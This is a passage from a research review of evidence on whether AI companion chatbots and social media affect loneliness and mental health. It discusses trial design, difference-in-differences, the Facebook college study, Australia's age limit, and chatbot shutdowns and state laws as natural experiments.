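People assigned to use a chatbot may also respond differently from people who choose to use one. Someone who would never have chosen a daily conversation may find it a chore, while a lonely person who seeks out a companion might gain more from it or become more dependent on it. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but an isolated older person may well respond differently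 from the average French adult.

*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), a trial registration, describes the treatment as a nudge. The researchers could encourage people to talk to AI but could not make them do it. Participants in both groups counted the days on which they discussed personal matters with AI, and the main analysis compared people by assigned group. If, to use invented figures, the encouraged group had such conversations on 18 days and the control group on 4, the trial would measure the effect of 14 extra days. If each day had the same effect, 28 extra days would have twice the measured effect. However, this calculation assumes that the encouragement affected people only by making them talk to AI. If being asked to reflect on their problems made people feel worse whether or not they talked to AI, the calculation would wrongly include that harm in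 the chatbot's effect.

Demand effects could bias the results in either direction. Many people have read that AI companions are isolating, and someone asked to confide in a chatbot for a month can easily guess what the researchers are studying. Participants in Fréget and colleagues' trial knew which group they were in. But they said they enjoyed the conversations and also reported being lonelier. Demand effects are less likely to explain that combination, since participants who wanted to make chatbots look bad would presumably have criticized the conversations too.

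Dropout could also bias the results. Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues expected a fifth of participants to drop out, and a pilot with 1,000 people had found no difference in dropout between the groups. They planned to check the full trial using Lee bounds. If more people finish in one group, researchers estimate the effect twice, once after removing the surplus from that group's loneliest participants and once after removing it from the least lonely. The two estimates show how far selective dropout could have moved the result in either direction. The method would also suit Zhao and colleagues' trial, where many more people finished in one group than in the other.

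The six results may disagree less than they seem to, because all of them are compatible with a small harm. If a month of personal conversations with AI raised loneliness by 0.05 SD, a short session could still bring relief, trials with fewer than 300 people would usually fail to detect the increase, and trials that compared chatbots with one another would miss it. The French trial is the best evidence of such a harm, at least when researchers ask ordinary adults to talk to AI about personal matters, but nobody has repeated it yet.

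### Chosen use inside a randomised trial

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what was assigned. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. Those who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This finding attracted much attention, but it is a correlation like those in the Character.AI survey.

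Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes much of the problem but doesn't account for later events. Someone who breaks up with a partner in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, so heavy use would correlate with loneliness even if ChatGPT had no effect. A single loneliness score is also an imperfect measure of how lonely someone usually is, so heavier users may have been lonelier at the start than their scores suggested.

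Guingrich and Graziano's trial gives a reason to be cautious about such correlations. People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), but people who saw the word games as more humanlike said the same about the games (0.33). The games are unlikely to have changed many friendships, so some people may simply give higher answers to both kinds of question. In the Replika group, those who saw it as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships, but their scores on a separate test of social health were no different.

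Kirk and colleagues also did not randomise people between daily use and a single session. They ran a second study with 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool, who talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. In the daily study, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies a figure of about 28% there. Repeated conversations may have made people more attached, but the two studies may also have attracted different people. Randomly assigning participants to one session or twenty would have distinguished between these explanations.

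The same comparison suggests that talking about politics with AI for a month improved emotional health, while talking about personal matters made no difference. Kirk and colleagues take this to mean that personal conversations are a missed opportunity but do no direct harm. That interpretation depends on the unrandomised comparison, because the randomised one shows only that people who discussed politics ended up in slightly better emotional health than those who discussed personal matters.

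### What repeated surveys could add

A one-month trial of the invented companion would show a benefit. That benefit would shrink slightly, from 0.095 SD after one week to 0.08 SD after four, and the decline would be the only sign of later problems. Even with weekly surveys, a one-month trial would almost never detect it.

The next table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the decline, assuming that people's loneliness scores correlate at 0.8 from one survey to another.

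| Length of trial | Surveys after the start | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4, weekly | About 25,000 |
| 3 months | 3, monthly | About 3,900 |
| 6 months | 6, monthly | About 450 |

The required number of participants falls so quickly because the trend moves further from its starting point in a longer trial, while the random error in each survey stays about the same. The six-month figure is optimistic because people's lives change over half a year, so their scores would be less closely related than the table assumes, and some participants would drop out. But even if the trial needed twice as many people, it would be smaller than Kirk and colleagues' main study. For slow effects, extending a trial by a few months is much more useful than recruiting thousands more people for a one-month trial.

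Fréget and colleagues surveyed people only at the start and the end, so we can't tell whether loneliness rose steadily over the 28 days, jumped in the first week and levelled off, or fell before it rose. Each pattern would lead to a very different prediction for a year of use. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* cites *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, a paper by the economist David McKenzie that argues for measuring outcomes more often in experiments. This trial would have benefited from doing so.

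In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people preferred warm models by a wide margin after one conversation, but the preference faded over twenty surveys. A single survey would have missed the change. Warm models also improved people's mood during conversations by an average of 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, but this advantage wore off over the month too. So did the feeling of being understood, which De Freitas and colleagues regard as the main reason that companions relieve loneliness. In the invented example, relief stays constant. If relief actually fades, a companion could start to do net harm sooner than in the example, although users might also get bored and stop using it.

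Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness only before and after the month, so their frequent surveys can show how attachment changed but not whether loneliness fell and then rose.

### What different doses could add

Chatbot researchers can give different groups models of different warmth, much as drug researchers give different groups different doses. Kirk and colleagues tested five versions of a model and found that attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate setting, halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest one. A trial with only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the peak. The typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than that setting, so making today's chatbots somewhat warmer could increase attachment, while making them much warmer could reduce it.

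Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which they consider a possible sign of dependence. That percentage means little by itself, because if both trends were random noise, about a quarter of people would fall into each of the four combinations. Comparing the experimental conditions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. There was about one more for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one.

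None of the six trials randomly assigned people to different amounts of daily use, though doing so could help reveal slow harm. Suppose, in the invented example, that tripling time with the companion gives no extra relief but makes loneliness build up three times as fast. After a month, the benefit would be 0.04 SD for the heavier users and 0.08 SD for people with ordinary use. If loneliness scores before and after the month correlated at 0.8, researchers would need about 3,500 people per group to detect that difference. That is a large trial, but far smaller than the one needed to detect the decline among people with ordinary use.

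A difference between doses would not prove that harm was accumulating, since half an hour of conversation might be less comforting than ten minutes simply because it is tiring. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to survey both groups repeatedly. A gap caused by tiredness should appear within days and then stay about the same, while one caused by weakening friendships should keep growing.

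The longest study of companion use, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months, but it did not assign anyone to use a chatbot. A randomised trial of that length would be harder to run because many people in the control group might start using companions on their own. If half of them did, and everyone in the other group kept to their assignment, the measured effect would be about half as large, and the trial would need four times as many people.

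An ethics committee might also object to asking people to confide in AI every day for a year, now that a large trial has linked a month of it to loneliness. Researchers could instead offer a free subscription to a random half of the people already planning to try a companion, and let them decide how much to use it. The offer would change use less than assigning people to use a chatbot would, so the trial would need more people, but its results would apply to the people most likely to become long-term users.

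## Natural experiments in social media research

In a natural experiment, researchers study an outside event, such as a launch or a ban, that changes some people's use of a technology but not other people's. The event affects whole groups of friends at once, which trials of scattered individuals can't reproduce, and it includes people who would never volunteer for a trial. Researchers can also follow the results for years. But exposure to the event isn't random, so it's harder to find a fair comparison group.

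### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences. For example, if one college gets a new social network and another doesn't, researchers can ask students at both about depression before and after the launch, then compare the changes.

| | Depressed before | Depressed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College with the network | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| College without it | 15% | 18% | +3 points |

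The two colleges differed by 8 points after the launch, but they already differed by 5 points before it. Depression rose by 6 points at the first college and by 3 points at the college without the network. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an effect of 3 points.

The parallel trends assumption is that without the network, depression at the first college would also have risen by 3 points, even if the colleges started at different levels. If the first college had doubled its fees that year, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the resulting stress to the network. The assumption is more believable if depression changed by similar amounts at the colleges in earlier years, which researchers can check, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the launch.

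Many services reach different places at different times. This staggered timing provides more comparisons, but some of them are misleading. Suppose a network raises distress by 0.05 SD in its first semester and by another 0.05 SD in each later semester.

| Added distress (SD) | Spring | Autumn | Next spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early college, launch in autumn | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Late college, launch next spring | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

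The comparison works from spring to autumn because only the early college changes. From autumn to the next spring, distress rises by 0.05 SD at both colleges, so the late launch appears to have no effect. This result is misleading because the early college is being used as a comparison while its students are still getting worse.

The standard regression for staggered launches includes comparisons with places where the product has already launched, so it tends to understate effects that build up over time. Newer methods compare each launch only with places where the product has not launched yet.

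### Facebook's launch at American colleges

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses difference-in-differences to study Facebook's early years. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in batches, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. By September 2005, about 85% of students at those colleges had a profile.

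The researchers collected launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the most recently added colleges. Their mental health data came from the National College Health Assessment, a survey with more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008. The association that runs the survey matched the two datasets and removed the colleges' names, leaving only the semester of each launch. The main analysis left out students who answered during that semester, because they might not have had Facebook yet.

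Braghieri and colleagues combined students' answers about symptoms, such as hopelessness and severe depression, with their answers about diagnoses, therapy and antidepressants into a single index. Facebook's arrival worsened this index by 0.085 SD, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.15. They estimate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%.

The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the estimate is an average over everyone at a college, including students who never joined. Those students may have felt left out, but harm to them can't account for much of the result. If they were the only ones harmed, their mental health would have had to worsen by 0.57 SD (the 0.085 SD average effect divided by their 15% share of students).

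The first colleges to get Facebook were more selective, and their students were wealthier and had worse mental health to begin with. Constant differences like these cancel out of the estimate, but differing trends would bias it. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends in the semesters before launch. Allowing each batch of colleges to follow its own steady trend reduced the estimate only slightly, to 0.077 SD.

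The researchers think the main cause was that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or had credit card debt, who might more easily feel that others were having a better time. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. They found no clear evidence that Facebook did harm by distracting students from their work.

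This evidence is indirect, since students living off campus could have suffered more for other reasons. If the explanation is right, the result is a poor guide to the effects of AI companions, which don't show users their classmates' social lives.

### An effect that grew with exposure

The methods designed for staggered launches show the harm increasing in the semesters after Facebook arrived. The standard regression shows a fairly flat effect, as expected from the invented example. But the newer methods could estimate effects for only two semesters after launch, because almost every college had Facebook by the end of 2005 and no comparison group was left.

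To study the effects of longer access, Braghieri and colleagues compared students who had been able to use Facebook for different lengths of time. In early spring 2006, for example, first-year students at Harvard had had access for one full semester and final-year students for more than three. Mental health was worse among students with longer access. Five semesters of access raised the chance of a recent depression diagnosis by about 32% and of being in therapy for depression by about 50%.

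Final-year students differ from first-years in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for age and year of study. They also found a similar pattern when they compared only students who answered the same survey at the same college. That comparison doesn't require parallel trends between colleges, but it assumes that the usual gap between first-years and final-years would have stayed the same without Facebook. If graduates' job prospects had worsened in those years, for example, final-year students' worries could look like an effect of longer access.

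This is much better evidence of a delayed effect than a five-week deactivation experiment could provide. However, the index contains no question about loneliness, and the study didn't test social skill.

The growing effect also casts doubt on the study's estimate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. That estimate assumes that the effect doesn't accumulate and that Facebook affected students in 2019 just as it had in 2005. The true share could be much larger or smaller.

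### Objections and replies

The Facebook of 2004 was very different from today's social media. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a critique on a statistics blog, points out that it had profiles and friend lists but no feed of posts or general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues reply that people could already compare themselves with others, and that video, phones and algorithmic feeds may have made this worse. They also accept that some later changes could have reduced the harm. Their data can't show whether the harm has grown or shrunk since then, so the study is much stronger evidence about Facebook in 2005 than about TikTok now.

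Another objection is that Facebook may have made students more willing to admit to poor mental health. If so, students should have skipped fewer of the mental health questions after it arrived, but they didn't. They also didn't report more eating disorders or illegal drug use, which carry stigma too. In a separate survey of more than 500 students, the index had a correlation of 0.66 with a standard depression questionnaire. Self-reports are imperfect, but greater openness seems unlikely to explain the result.

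The timing of the launches is a more serious weakness. The study covers hundreds of colleges, but Facebook launched at them in only four semesters. Anything else that harmed students at selective colleges first and reached other colleges a year later could look like an effect of Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues got similar results when they left out each batch of colleges in turn. Comparing students within the same college also helps, because the effect of an event that affected all years equally would cancel out. A rival explanation would have to follow Facebook's order of launch and also affect students more the longer they had been at a college with access, and there is no obvious candidate.

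The effect on severe depression was 0.07 SD, close to the 0.09 SD improvement in feelings of depression among people who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment. Braghieri and colleagues suggest the harm may therefore have come mostly from using Facebook and less from changes in how everyone else behaved. But the studies were 13 years apart and covered different people, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

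Other natural experiments study internet access as a whole. *Lost in the Net?* (Donati, Durante and others, 2022), an Italian study cited by Braghieri and colleagues, found that high-speed internet increased mental disorders among young adults. This supports the idea that something online was harmful, but broadband also brings games, films and news, so studying access alone can't show how much of the harm came from social media.

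### Australia's minimum age

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considered that the law covered ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalties. Children can still view some content without an account.

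Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). The protocol for the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, estimated that the law would affect about 1.2 million young people, which works out to roughly four accounts each. The number of closed accounts does not show how many children left social media, since they may have had accounts they never used, kept one of several or opened new ones.

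eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes a two-year study of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with one parent. They answered a first survey just before or around the start of the law, and the plan includes further surveys after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Some children also agreed to share records of their phone use, school results or medical care. eSafety runs the study with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, whose researchers can publish their findings without its approval. That matters because eSafety also enforces the law.

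The first results, in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), cover 803 children aged 10 to 15. After three months, the share with an account on a restricted platform had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks had fallen only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Sleep, self-esteem, distress, wellbeing and time spent with friends in person had not changed significantly.

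Children's beliefs about each other changed more than their behaviour. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. One teenager felt less left out because more friends were now off social media too. One would expect these changes if a ban weakened a collective trap, although publicity about the law could also have changed children's beliefs.

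### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) evaluated the law independently of eSafety in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*. They surveyed 436 teenagers before the law began and 408 of them again about three months later. The table shows the share who used social media every day.

| Age at follow-up | Before | After | Change |
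|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 13 | 51% | 49% | −2 points |
| 14 to 15 | 78% | 69% | −9 points |
| 16 and over | 80% | 89% | +9 points |

Subtracting the change among the oldest group from the change among 14- and 15-year-olds gives a fall of 18 points, but half of that comes from the increase among about 100 older teenagers. Their use may have been rising anyway, in which case the trends were not parallel. Some of them had also turned 16 during the study and so had spent part of it under the restrictions.

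Barnes and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. A teenager aged 15 years and 11 months should be much like one aged 16 years and 1 month, except in how the law treats them. A sudden jump in use at 16 would therefore suggest that the law had an effect.

Most participants were too far from the cut-off age of 16 to be useful, so the comparison of daily use relied on 49 teenagers below it and 38 above it. It found a difference of 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The study therefore can't show whether the law had a large effect, a small one or none. The researchers had optimistically planned the sample to detect a difference of 45 points.

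A larger sample would not solve two other problems. Australians can start learning to drive at 16, and many change or leave school around then, so their use of social media might change anyway. Also, if 15-year-olds left Instagram, their 16-year-old friends would have less reason to use it, and comparing the two age groups would miss the change they shared.

### Evasion and the missing comparison group

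Many children did not need to evade the restrictions. Half of the children eSafety surveyed who still had accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and another 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Barnes and colleagues found that 15% to 19% (depending on age) of under-16s who still used restricted platforms did so through a fake account, while only 2% to 3% used a virtual private network or proxy to hide their location.

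Such weak enforcement makes the wellbeing results almost uninformative. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.10 SD and had no effect on anyone else, average wellbeing would improve by 0.01 SD, because the share with accounts fell by only about 10 percentage points. Detecting that improvement would take about 157,000 children per group by the sample-size formula used earlier. Measuring the same children twice, with the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier, would reduce this to about 57,000 per group.

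The law also applies to the whole country, so the official evaluation has no comparison group of Australian children who aren't covered by the law. The evaluation's first survey ran into the summer holidays, and the next took place during term. In the second survey, children reported doing more homework, but being in term could explain that as easily as the law. Wellbeing may also vary with the school year, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate that variation from the law's effect.

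eSafety plans to compare children who comply with the restrictions and children who don't. This brings back the problem of confounding, because children who keep their accounts may be more attached to social media or have more permissive parents. Tracking changes in each child would help, but not necessarily enough, since that approach worked for Instagram but not for Facebook in the 2020 deactivation experiment.

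Children may also switch to other services. Those in the official study reported using messaging services and online games more often after the law began. When Barnes and colleagues asked teenagers about AI companions, 23% to 40%, depending on their age, said they were using them less, while 8% to 12% said they were using them more. These answers give no sign of a general move from social media to chatbots, but they rely on teenagers' own impressions of how their habits had changed.

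### Following the effects for years

eSafety expects that some effects of the law could take five to ten years to appear, but its study lasts only two. It also expects about half the participants to drop out at each survey, leaving 450 to 560 pairs at the end. If families who are struggling drop out more often, the remaining children will seem to be doing better than they are. By the end of May 2026, only 127 children were still sharing their phone records.

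Comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16 won't reveal slow effects, even if the study continues for a decade, because both groups will have spent almost the same number of years under the restrictions. This will still be true in 2031, for example. Researchers would have to compare teenagers who grew up under the law with those who turned 16 before it began, ideally at the same age. But those groups would grow up in different years, and much else will have changed, including how many teenagers talk to chatbots.

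Other countries could provide the missing comparison. If 17-year-olds' mental health changed in Australia but not in similar countries without an age limit, the law would be a more plausible cause. But there may soon be few such countries. Barnes and colleagues note that Britain announced a similar ban in June 2026 and that France's National Assembly has voted for a limit of 15. Researchers could still compare countries whose laws start at different times, but they would need to survey teenagers in each country before its law takes effect, using the same questions.

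## Chatbot shutdowns, feature removals and age limits as natural experiments

Companies and lawmakers sometimes take AI companions away or change them suddenly. Researchers can study the effects without withdrawing anyone's companion themselves, and these events also affect attached users who would refuse to join a deactivation experiment. The events differ in who could serve as a comparison group, how much notice users had and what they could switch to.

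| Event | Who lost what | Possible comparison | Notice | Easy substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Users worldwide: erotic role-play | Users of other companions | None | Other apps |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT users: the usual model | Paying users, who got it back | Little or none | GPT-5, or a subscription |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Under-18s: open-ended chat | Users just over 18 | Four weeks | A false age, other apps |
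| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Remaining users: the model | Users of other models | Some weeks | Newer models |
| App closures | All users: the companion | Users of rival apps | Varies | Rival apps |
| Outages | All users, for some hours | The same hours on other days | None | Other apps |
| US state laws, from November 2025 | Mainly minors: certain features | Teenagers in other states | Months | A false age, unregulated apps |

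No published study seems to have surveyed the same users about their loneliness before and after any of these events. Researchers have mostly relied on what people wrote online.

### Replika's change in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. As De Freitas and colleagues describe, Replika then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide without warning. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version.

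The timing suits a natural experiment because an Italian regulator's decision was unrelated to how lonely American users were. Finding a comparison group is harder. Free users never had the feature, but some also complained that their companion's personality had changed. The cut-off for restoring the old version separates people who joined on 31 January from similar people who joined a few days later, but neither group had used Replika long enough to show the effects of a year's use.

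De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Positive and negative posts were about equally common before Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, but afterwards negative posts outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the season can't explain the rise. Posts containing phrases from a list of mental health terms, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%).

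Many users were upset about the changes to Replika. Of 100 posts that software had labelled sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion. But the number of posts per day quadrupled, and the study compared posts rather than following the same people over time. Users who had never posted before may have started posting to complain, which would make the posts sadder overall even if regular posters felt no worse. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321, so some of the anger was about money. De Freitas and colleagues accept that the posts alone can't establish causation.

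The same researchers also ran a randomised experiment in which 320 companion users imagined an update. People told that their companion had turned cold rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those told that nothing had changed. The rating was 39 when people had the option to restore the old companion. This is good evidence about how people react to an imagined loss, but it can't show how lonely they would be months after a real one.

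### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash. In early 2026 it announced a further withdrawal, which took effect that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

These users still had a chatbot, but some felt that they had lost a particular companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, quotes a user who wrote of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes users who tried to recreate their companion on another model with written instructions. Some succeeded, while others found the result unrecognisable. Researchers therefore can't tell from the date of the switch how much any given person lost.

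Self-selection would bias a comparison between paying users, who got GPT-4o back, and free users, who did not. Free users who missed the model badly enough could subscribe, so those who remained would mostly be people who didn't mind its absence or couldn't afford the fee.

Users also post negative comments for different reasons. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments just after the August switch, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and others that complained only about the new model's reasoning.

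These posts express grief, whereas people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks in a randomised experiment by Zhao and colleagues became less lonely. Few of those participants treated ChatGPT as a friend, which may fully explain the difference. But users posting straight after losing a companion would be distressed even if it had been making them lonelier.

### A shutdown after a year of use

Suppose the companion in the invented example shuts down after someone has used it for a year. As before, the relief of 0.10 SD ends at once and the added loneliness fades gradually. This time, the example also includes the loneliness that keeps building up under continued use, because over six months the increase is too large to ignore.

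| Time since shutdown | After the shutdown (SD) | With continued use (SD) | Effect of the shutdown (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | +0.24 | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| 2 weeks | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| 1 month | +0.15 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| 3 months | +0.06 | +0.20 | −0.14 |
| 6 months | +0.01 | +0.26 | −0.25 |

The shutdown immediately makes this person 0.10 SD lonelier, but six months later they are about 0.25 SD less lonely than if they had kept the companion. The effect changes sign just before the end of the fourth week. The posts De Freitas and colleagues studied end on 28 February, 25 days after Replika's change, so in the example they would all come from the period when losing the companion still looks harmful.

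Suppose instead that the companion had provided the same relief without doing any slow harm. Its shutdown would also make people 0.10 SD lonelier on the first day, but they would still be 0.10 SD lonelier six months later. The harmful and helpful companions would look identical on the first day, when grief is strongest and people have most reason to post. Posts from the first weeks can show how painful a loss was, but they reveal little about whether people end up more or less lonely.

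The early distress still matters, because a brief crisis can be dangerous. But researchers also need events that keep people away from a companion for months, and they need to keep asking the same people how they are.

### Character.AI's limit for under-18s

Character.AI's age limit lasts long enough to serve as a natural experiment. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025). The change took effect on 25 November, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. It affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025), or roughly two million people.

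Character.AI gave teenagers four weeks' notice of its ban and limited their chat time in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). A survey in mid-November would have been too late for a clean baseline, because some users may already have been cutting down, looking for another app or dreading the ban. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor warned that teenagers who detached from a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm. Some users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) felt that age restrictions took away a way of coping, and wanted time to adjust.

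Researchers could compare users just under and just over 18, but this has the same weaknesses as the comparison around Australia's age limit of 16. Many people leave school or home at 18, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) says that it was easy to sign up with a false age.

Researchers could also compare users by birthday. If the company lets people back in when they turn 18, a user who turned 18 in December 2025 lost open-ended chat for a few weeks, while one who had just turned 17 lost it for almost a year. The length of the loss would depend on birth date, which users did not choose. The eleven-month age difference could itself affect the results, so researchers would need to make the same comparison among teenagers who had never used Character.AI and subtract any difference they found.

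Australia's age limit on social media accounts began only 15 days after Character.AI's change. Some of the Australian teenagers who told Barnes and colleagues that they were using AI companions less may have been describing the effect of Character.AI's rule. In Australia, the effects of either restriction would be hard to separate from those of the other.

### Closures and outages

Unlike an update, a closure removes a companion completely. But companies have most reason to close failing apps, so many users may leave before the last day, and those who remain are likely to be unusually attached. Do and colleagues found immediate distress on Reddit, but we can't tell from this whether people were better or worse off a year later.

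Outages, by contrast, come without warning and affect attached and casual users alike. Researchers could compare places where an outage fell in the evening with places where it fell during the working day. If people sent more messages to friends on evenings when their companion was unavailable, that would be fairly direct evidence of displacement. But an interruption of a few hours can't reveal an effect that takes months to build up or fade.

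### State laws with different starting dates

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Researchers could use these staggered dates as a natural experiment, much as Braghieri and colleagues used Facebook's arrival at different colleges.

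The first state chatbot laws probably changed too little to be useful natural experiments. New York's, in force since 5 November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer people at risk of self-harm to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's followed on 1 January 2026 and added a break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026), but a teenager who chats for an hour each night might never see one.

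The 2027 laws change the companions themselves. From 1 January, New York will ban chatbots from flattering under-18s or claiming to have emotions or a real relationship with them (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Washington's law restricts romantic bonds with minors (IAPP, *A view from DC*) and starts on the same day, as does Oregon's (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). California's second law requires companies to switch off chatbots' long-term memory for children by default. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, and companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections (Eichen and Leong).

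Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial also varied a chatbot's warmth and memory. These laws could vary the same features for years, and among teenagers who chose to use a companion. In the first half of 2027, researchers could use teenagers in California as a comparison group for those in New York.

That comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest state's rules nationwide. Other laws could also confuse the results. ABC News reports that California's governor has signed a ban on addictive social media features for under-16s. Researchers could avoid much of that problem by studying 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the chatbot law covers and the social media law does not. Enforcement may be better than at Character.AI, since LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York's law requires several methods of checking age. But with only a few states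 on each side of the comparison, any other change in teenagers' lives in one state could look like an effect of the law, no matter how many teenagers took part.

### Matching people who took up Replika

The most ambitious study of Reddit posts covers a longer period, but it follows people who started using a companion rather than people who lost one. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Replika users by searching a Replika forum for the phrases "my Replika" and "my Rep". They then collected everything these users had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum.

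Replika users may have differed from other people before they tried Replika, so the researchers used matching, which compares people who looked alike beforehand. They first collected three groups of other Reddit users, one from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, one from forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and one from forums about films and cute animals. People in the third group had not posted about AI assistants, so the researchers gave each of them an artificial starting date.

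For each person, the researchers recorded how often they posted, which common words they used, and how many of their posts showed signs of loneliness, depression or other distress. Two people will almost never match on hundreds of characteristics, so the researchers used a statistical model to combine each person's characteristics into a propensity score, the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that someone with those characteristics belongs to the Replika group. For example, a person who often wrote about feeling alone might score 0.6, and one who mostly discussed football might score 0.1.

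The researchers divided the scores into 100 bands, discarded extreme scores and removed bands with too few people. Within each remaining band, they compared Replika users with the others, then averaged the differences across bands, giving more weight to bands with more Replika users. They combined this method with difference-in-differences.

After these steps, 1,984 Replika users remained. Matching tends to discard people unlike anyone in the comparison groups, and these people may have the most unusual attachments. The matched groups still differed by up to 0.23 SD on some characteristics, which is within the researchers' limit of 0.25 SD but more than twice the effect on loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

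The table shows how the share of posts with signs of each problem changed among Replika users, relative to each comparison group, in percentage points.

| Signs of | Chatbot forums | Voice assistant forums | Film and animal forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | No clear difference | +0.54 |

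The paper also reports increases in loneliness of 63% to 106%, but based on the figures in the table, these amount to only about one extra lonely post in every 200.

Other results were more favourable or harder to interpret. Replika users wrote more about relationships than all three comparison groups. They also expressed more grief than two of the groups, which Yuan and colleagues see as a sign that companions may help people put difficult feelings into words. Posting frequency rose relative to people from the voice assistant forums but fell relative to the other two groups, so with only one comparison group, the result would have depended on which group was chosen.

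The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users. One had rehearsed a conversation with a friend by talking to a fictional character similar to that friend. Another no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough.

### Why posts are a weak measure of loneliness

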